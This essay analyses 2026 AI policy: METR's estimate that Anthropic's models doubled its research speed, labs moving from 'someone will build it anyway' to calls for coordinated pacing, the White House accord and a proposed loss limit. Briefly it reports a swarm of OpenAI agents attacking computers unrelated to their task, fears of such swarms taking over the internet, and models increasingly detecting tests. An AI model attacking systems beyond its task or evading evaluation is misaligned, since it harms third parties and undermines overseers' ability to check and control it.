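Estimates based on past lags assume that leaders and followers will keep progressing at similar rates, which may not hold if the leader's own models help it do research. In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining how much this had happened at Anthropic, using about 15 interviews and a large amount of internal data. Their main conclusion, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

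Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

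Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

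METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that is right and progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. The guess is very uncertain. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

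Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and simple arithmetic supports its caution. In the formula that Tadepalli used, the rate of progress grows as research labour to the power of 0.55, so 12 times as much labour would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range. Doubling the rate would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

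Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a different measure, the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as it was between 2021 and 2024. Assuming the new code was as good as the old, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but others at METR disagree with him.

Outsiders can't check much of the case. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, but not what they covered. Its team didn't fully agree about what the evidence meant. The public version of an earlier Anthropic report was also less alarming than the private one. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding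 up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

### When a replacement falls behind

If METR is roughly right, the feedback could make a leader harder to replace. Suppose a rival is three months behind, and the leader doubles its speed with the help of its own models while the rival continues at the old rate. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the rival has made one, so the rival is 15 months behind. If the leader closed at that point, the rival would need 15 months to reach the same level.

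The result changes if the rival gets the same help. If both companies double their speed, the rival is still behind by what used to be three months of progress, but it can close that gap in six weeks. The feedback would then make the leader easier to replace. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show which case is closer to the truth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is also trying to build an AI researcher, and says it is making strong progress.

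Whether rivals can keep up may depend on their access to the leader's models. If a company sells its best model, competitors can use it to write code and run experiments, which gives them some of the leader's speed. But much of Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which it finished training between July and October 2026. Its staff could use these models while competitors could not. A leader that keeps its best models private for longer, even for safety reasons, might therefore increase its lead.

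The feedback also affects how much a delay slows progress. The AI Futures Project modelled a rule that every new frontier model must wait 60 to 90 days before anyone uses it to develop better ones. It estimated that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Even a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, compared with 2 to 3 days for Anthropic's six-week training delay. The waiting period has more effect because it interrupts the feedback each time a better model appears. The longer estimate rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

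None of the estimates supports the fixed-course reading, which implies that these delays should all be zero, and the larger estimates give policymakers months to work with. But the forecasters have little basis for precise estimates, because they have no example of a feedback like this running to completion and they recently underestimated its speed. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident that it had found them all.

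## Developers who relied on the premise call for limits, 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him within two days. In November Anthropic delayed one of its own training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI had both justified building AI partly by arguing that somebody else would, and their current proposals help clarify what they meant.

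### What Amodei ruled out in January

The January claim comes near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei supports it by arguing that the method for building powerful AI is simple, that rivals would replace any company that held back, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if every democracy stopped.

These are all reasons to think that somebody will build powerful AI. The conclusion about slowing also requires that those who carry on would be nearly as fast as those who stopped. That is plausible if one American company drops out, but much less plausible if all of them do, since Chinese developers are months behind, have a fraction of the compute and learn a good deal from American models. Powerful AI would then probably arrive later, but an autocracy might build it first. Amodei had a serious argument that such a slowdown would be dangerous, but he presented it as showing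 that a slowdown was impossible.

Amodei allowed one exception, "a slight moderation in AI development". If democracies denied chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, they would gain a buffer of time to build AI more carefully, while a common legal framework governed the race among their own companies. In a footnote, he limited the buffer to a few years because he expected autocracies to eventually make their own chips. He was not optimistic even about this plan. American policymakers had largely rejected the export controls and regulation that Anthropic had asked for, and he thought AI was such a "glittering" prize that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

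Amodei is less final at the start of the same essay, where he sees a decent chance that "much more significant action" will eventually be justified if stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger appears. He also warns against believing that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling. AI Now and other critics make the same complaint about the belief that powerful AI is inevitable, and it is hard to see why only one of these beliefs would be self-fulfilling.

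### Anthropic withdraws a promise to stop alone

A month later Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, instead separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

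The two lists are similar for the less advanced dangers. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standard for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. The lists differ for models that could automate AI research, which the policy defines as compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. The industry-wide standard says a developer of such a model should be able to make a strong case that even a leading government couldn't steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, records of all its critical development work and an outside review, but it doesn't guarantee that the result will be safe.

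Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

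The argument has a gap because if one developer pauses, the fastest of those remaining will set the pace, and that developer may not be the most careless. How much safety is lost depends on which developer that is. For Anthropic in 2026, it would probably have been OpenAI, which has a similar policy. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was withdrawing the promise before keeping it had put the company at much of a disadvantage.

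The company's defence is that it would have had to break or dilute the promise later. In an assessment of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that the rules had forced it to develop better filters against misuse and that rivals had adopted similar frameworks. It had also expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. The old policy also implied some protections that no company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND considers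 its highest standard of security for models "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But a promise to stop is most useful when keeping it would hurt the company. The old policy was the clearest evidence that Anthropic would act against its commercial interest if the danger grew. One of its board members, quoted by Semafor, described the new approach as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

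Under the commitments that remain in the new policy, Anthropic will follow the industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This is a partial yes to the question, suggested by Parfit's cases, of whether a developer would stop if the others did. But Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met, as OpenAI does with its promise to stop and assist a rival.

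### Twelve hundred employees ask for a brake

Pressure for joint action grew over the summer. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory government testing of advanced models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI and society, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that antitrust law might forbid such a pause, because agreements between competitors to produce less are legally suspect even when made for good reasons.

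In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

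The letter did not call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks this was its main strength, because people could sign it without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down or how serious the danger was. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic and Pachocki from OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the request. Musk's company was conspicuously absent. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include everyone who listed the company as an employer on LinkedIn.

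Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a general agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by carrying on even if the others stop, so only penalties can hold an agreement together. The companies' public statements describe something closer to Grace's game with a 50% chance of destruction, where each player wants to do what the other does. Companies in that position mostly need to know that their rivals are keeping to the agreement. But a company can easily claim to be in this position, so its behaviour under an actual agreement would be better evidence.

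The claim that "no company can afford to brake alone" is also too strong for short delays. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and remained one of the two leading developers. A company with a lead of a few months can lose some weeks and stay ahead, but it is much less able to absorb a delay with no fixed end.

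### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI argued in a letter to the companies that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei published the essay in which he changed his position.

Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but improve their abilities more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought that a swarm as badly behaved but more capable could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

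His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because of antitrust law.
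3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators are meant to make the other steps believable. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. If each company fears that its rivals will cheat, an outsider who can see their training runs reduces that fear. The steps need not come in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

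Amodei still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because he doubts anyone could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of evidence about how training goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them another year or two before models became critically dangerous.

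This view is reasonable for laboratory research, but other work needed for a slowdown also takes time. The employees complained in July 2026 that the world had no technical or legal tools for slowing AI. Governments could have worked on inspection, antitrust exemptions and talks with China at any point after 2023, and none of that work needed advanced models. Amodei's objection is also quite different from the one he made in January. The danger he described in September bears directly on whether a slowdown would be useful, but not on whether anyone could bring one about.

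It may have affected the second by changing what his rivals wanted. On the same day, Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The next day he added that companies need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption. In 2015 he had thought that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, though slowing development is a smaller request than stopping it. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a body that would test frontier models before release.

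### Washington and Beijing

The governments were much less receptive. Trump rejected pacing on the grounds that it would benefit China. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that two days after the essay, Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by contrast described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

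Both governments had some basis for their suspicion, because the plan asks America to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation along with the talks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* examines this tension using a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the choices of two racing countries depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Depending on these values, there are four possible situations:

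| Situation | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up |
| Preemption | Both race |

Amodei's plan treats the contest with China as a case of Subversion and uses chip controls to stop the sprint. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see losing control as more harmful, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't change that view. This is a reason to share evidence of accidents with Beijing, which the September essay covers in one sentence. That conclusion depends on the model being right, and chip controls could still limit how fast a follower can sprint. The model also suggests that Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI wins", is itself harmful, because the more each side thinks the winner will gain, the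 fewer agreements are worth keeping.

A speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei's model for one is SALT, the arms talks in which America and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody can observe from outside how fast an AI is improving itself. The New Indian Express suggests a different precedent, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. A first agreement with China along those lines would cover whatever each side can check, such as large data centres, but not the speed of research.

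Some cooperation followed anyway. A state visit in September led to steps towards a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and in November Amodei praised the White House for them. The hotline would let the two governments share evidence that might make both more worried, though it would not limit anyone's research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The page-long text, most of which appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, asks each company for four layers of control:

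1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

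The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law might make sense. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign.

The accord's four layers do not limit the speed of development. The accord makes "every company" responsible for developing "its own technology safely", whereas Anthropic had argued in February that one company's precautions are not enough because the danger depends on all companies. Amodei later described the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. It does require an outside evaluator, but an auditor who visits occasionally would satisfy the wording. Trump said at the ceremony that there would be a winner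 and a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord is still some evidence against the idea that rivals can't agree on anything. Five competing developers and their main chip supplier accepted the same list of controls less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. But the controls added little burden, since the leading companies already tested their models and OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators.

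### A limit on loss

In November, in the OpenAI post that revealed the company's losses, Pachocki made the more specific proposal that developers agree on limits, defined by loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI well enough. They would have to define "well enough" in advance as a concrete achievement, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. When developers reached that milestone, they would set the next limit.

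He thinks the need will arise soon. He expects that as loss falls further, unforeseen abilities will appear, models will detect tests more often, and today's methods of checking their behaviour will work less well. He also expects AI to speed up pretraining research more than alignment research.

Governments would have to keep lowering a limit on compute as training methods improved, but not a limit on loss, because loss measures the result of training. The scaling laws that made powerful AI look inevitable would also help people control when it arrives. Developers can use them to forecast a model's loss before training it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so they could tell in advance whether a planned run would go below the limit.

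The proposal's weaknesses are also practical. Pachocki admits that companies test on different text. He also admits that loss doesn't capture the gains from reasoning, which is presumably why he wants "other measurements" too. A company could also cheat by changing its tokenizer. If the new tokenizer split the test text into 5% fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 0.69 would score about 0.73 and appear to comply with a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but a company could still raise its model's loss by leaving text resembling the test out of the training data. Inspectors would need access to the model and its data, so the proposal would still depend on evaluators like Amodei's.

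### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law and lists several things Anthropic would do without one. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

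The largest voluntary measure is the six-week delay in pretraining, until January. Amodei said no incident prompted it. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei says these steps show that the company believes in the principles it wants in law.

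The training delay does little to postpone danger, since forecasters expect it to have an effect of only a few days. It makes more sense as an attempt to start a race to the top, which helps only if others copy it. The 14-day wait is a better rule for others to copy, because forecasters expect such a rule to cause a longer delay and a law could apply it to everyone.

Outsiders would have trouble checking either measure. A training run that begins in January looks the same whether the company moved it from November or had always planned it for January. Checking the 14-day wait would mean watching how hundreds of researchers use a model and deciding whether tasks like fixing a fault in the training software count as capabilities research. Evaluators inside the company could check both measures. But Mowshowitz writes in his commentary on the second essay that evaluators have not received the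 full access the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He applauds the original commitment and thinks it is still good that the companies let evaluators in at all.

He is also unsure that the proposed law would have much force, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed little. He adds that Anthropic already prepares one document to comply with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He strongly supports Amodei on liability and on leaving states free to go further.

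### Has the premise changed?

The year's documents are easier to compare side by side:

| Document | One company alone | Companies in democracies together | Agreement with authoritarian countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| January essay | Others would build AI nearly as fast | Can build more carefully for a few years if chip controls work | Amodei sees no way to persuade them to stop |
| February policy | A pause could make the world less safe | Should meet shared standards, preferably under outside regulation | Countries should harmonise their rules |
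| July letter | Under pressure not to slow down | Lack the tools to slow down | America should support an effort to develop the tools |
| September essay | Should admit evaluators | Should limit the rate of progress | Worth attempting, if both sides can verify it |
| November essay | Can delay a run and wait before using new models | Should face speed limits in law | Worth pursuing, with export controls |

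On a charitable reading, the premise was always about a developer acting alone. The first column mostly supports this. Anthropic never claimed that its own restraint would stop AI, and its steps in November are small enough to fit the view that rivals would replace it. The February policy and the July letter both explicitly distinguish acting alone from acting together. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found even the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That essay's exception for chip controls already contained a modest form of the plan for democracies.

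However, the January passage is hard to fit into this reading. In it, Amodei considers the case in which all companies in democratic countries slow down "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree", and dismisses it because authoritarian countries would keep going. That is the coalition reading, and he now asks for roughly what he dismissed. He can reply that he had promised to reconsider if the evidence of danger grew stronger, and that it did. But his objection in January was that a slowdown was untenable, not that it was unnecessary. A dangerous incident at OpenAI gives China no new reason to stop unless it frightens China too.

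Another possibility is that he was too pessimistic about other people. His main rivals agreed with him in public almost as soon as he asked. The American government had shown in the summer that it could restrain its own industry, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its two best models for several weeks. But events since September have borne out part of what he wrote in January. Trump refused, Chinese state media attacked the plan, and the only joint agreement so far does not limit speed. Nobody has yet tested whether the companies would keep to an agreement that limited it.

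Harsher critics think the premise was an excuse for racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He argues that technology develops where it is profitable, and that regulation changes what is profitable. He points out that Amodei called for restraint when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He objects above all to letting the industry police itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also suspects a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not impress investors.

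The timing does look convenient for Anthropic, which in February gave up a promise that might have forced it to stop and in September proposed limits that would also bind its competitors. A leading company can gain from rules that preserve its lead. But the same facts fit an honest company that thinks stopping is useful only if its competitors stop too, and a leader whose models speed up its own research also has the most to lose from a limit on the pace of development. Amodei agrees with Karpf that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and the law he proposes would bind Anthropic. If he were using safety as a cover, one would expect him to resist liability and welcome a weak federal law that overrode state laws, but he has opposed both positions.

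Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic draws its rivals towards better practices as well as towards superintelligence, but he considers the safety standard at the "top" woefully inadequate. This criticism doesn't depend on motives. The pull towards the best current practices is worth some acceleration only to someone who thinks those practices are good enough.

Amodei still opposes a pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although the September essay had listed a full pause as the highest of four levels of possible agreement with China. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone who matters joined it, and suspects the answer is no. "Infeasible" is the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Amodei calls a pause "undesirable" partly because he fears an autocracy would get there first, but also because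 he expects benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. If those last two reasons are enough by themselves, he would favour building powerful AI even in a world that could agree not to, and his argument would not depend on the claim that it is coming regardless.
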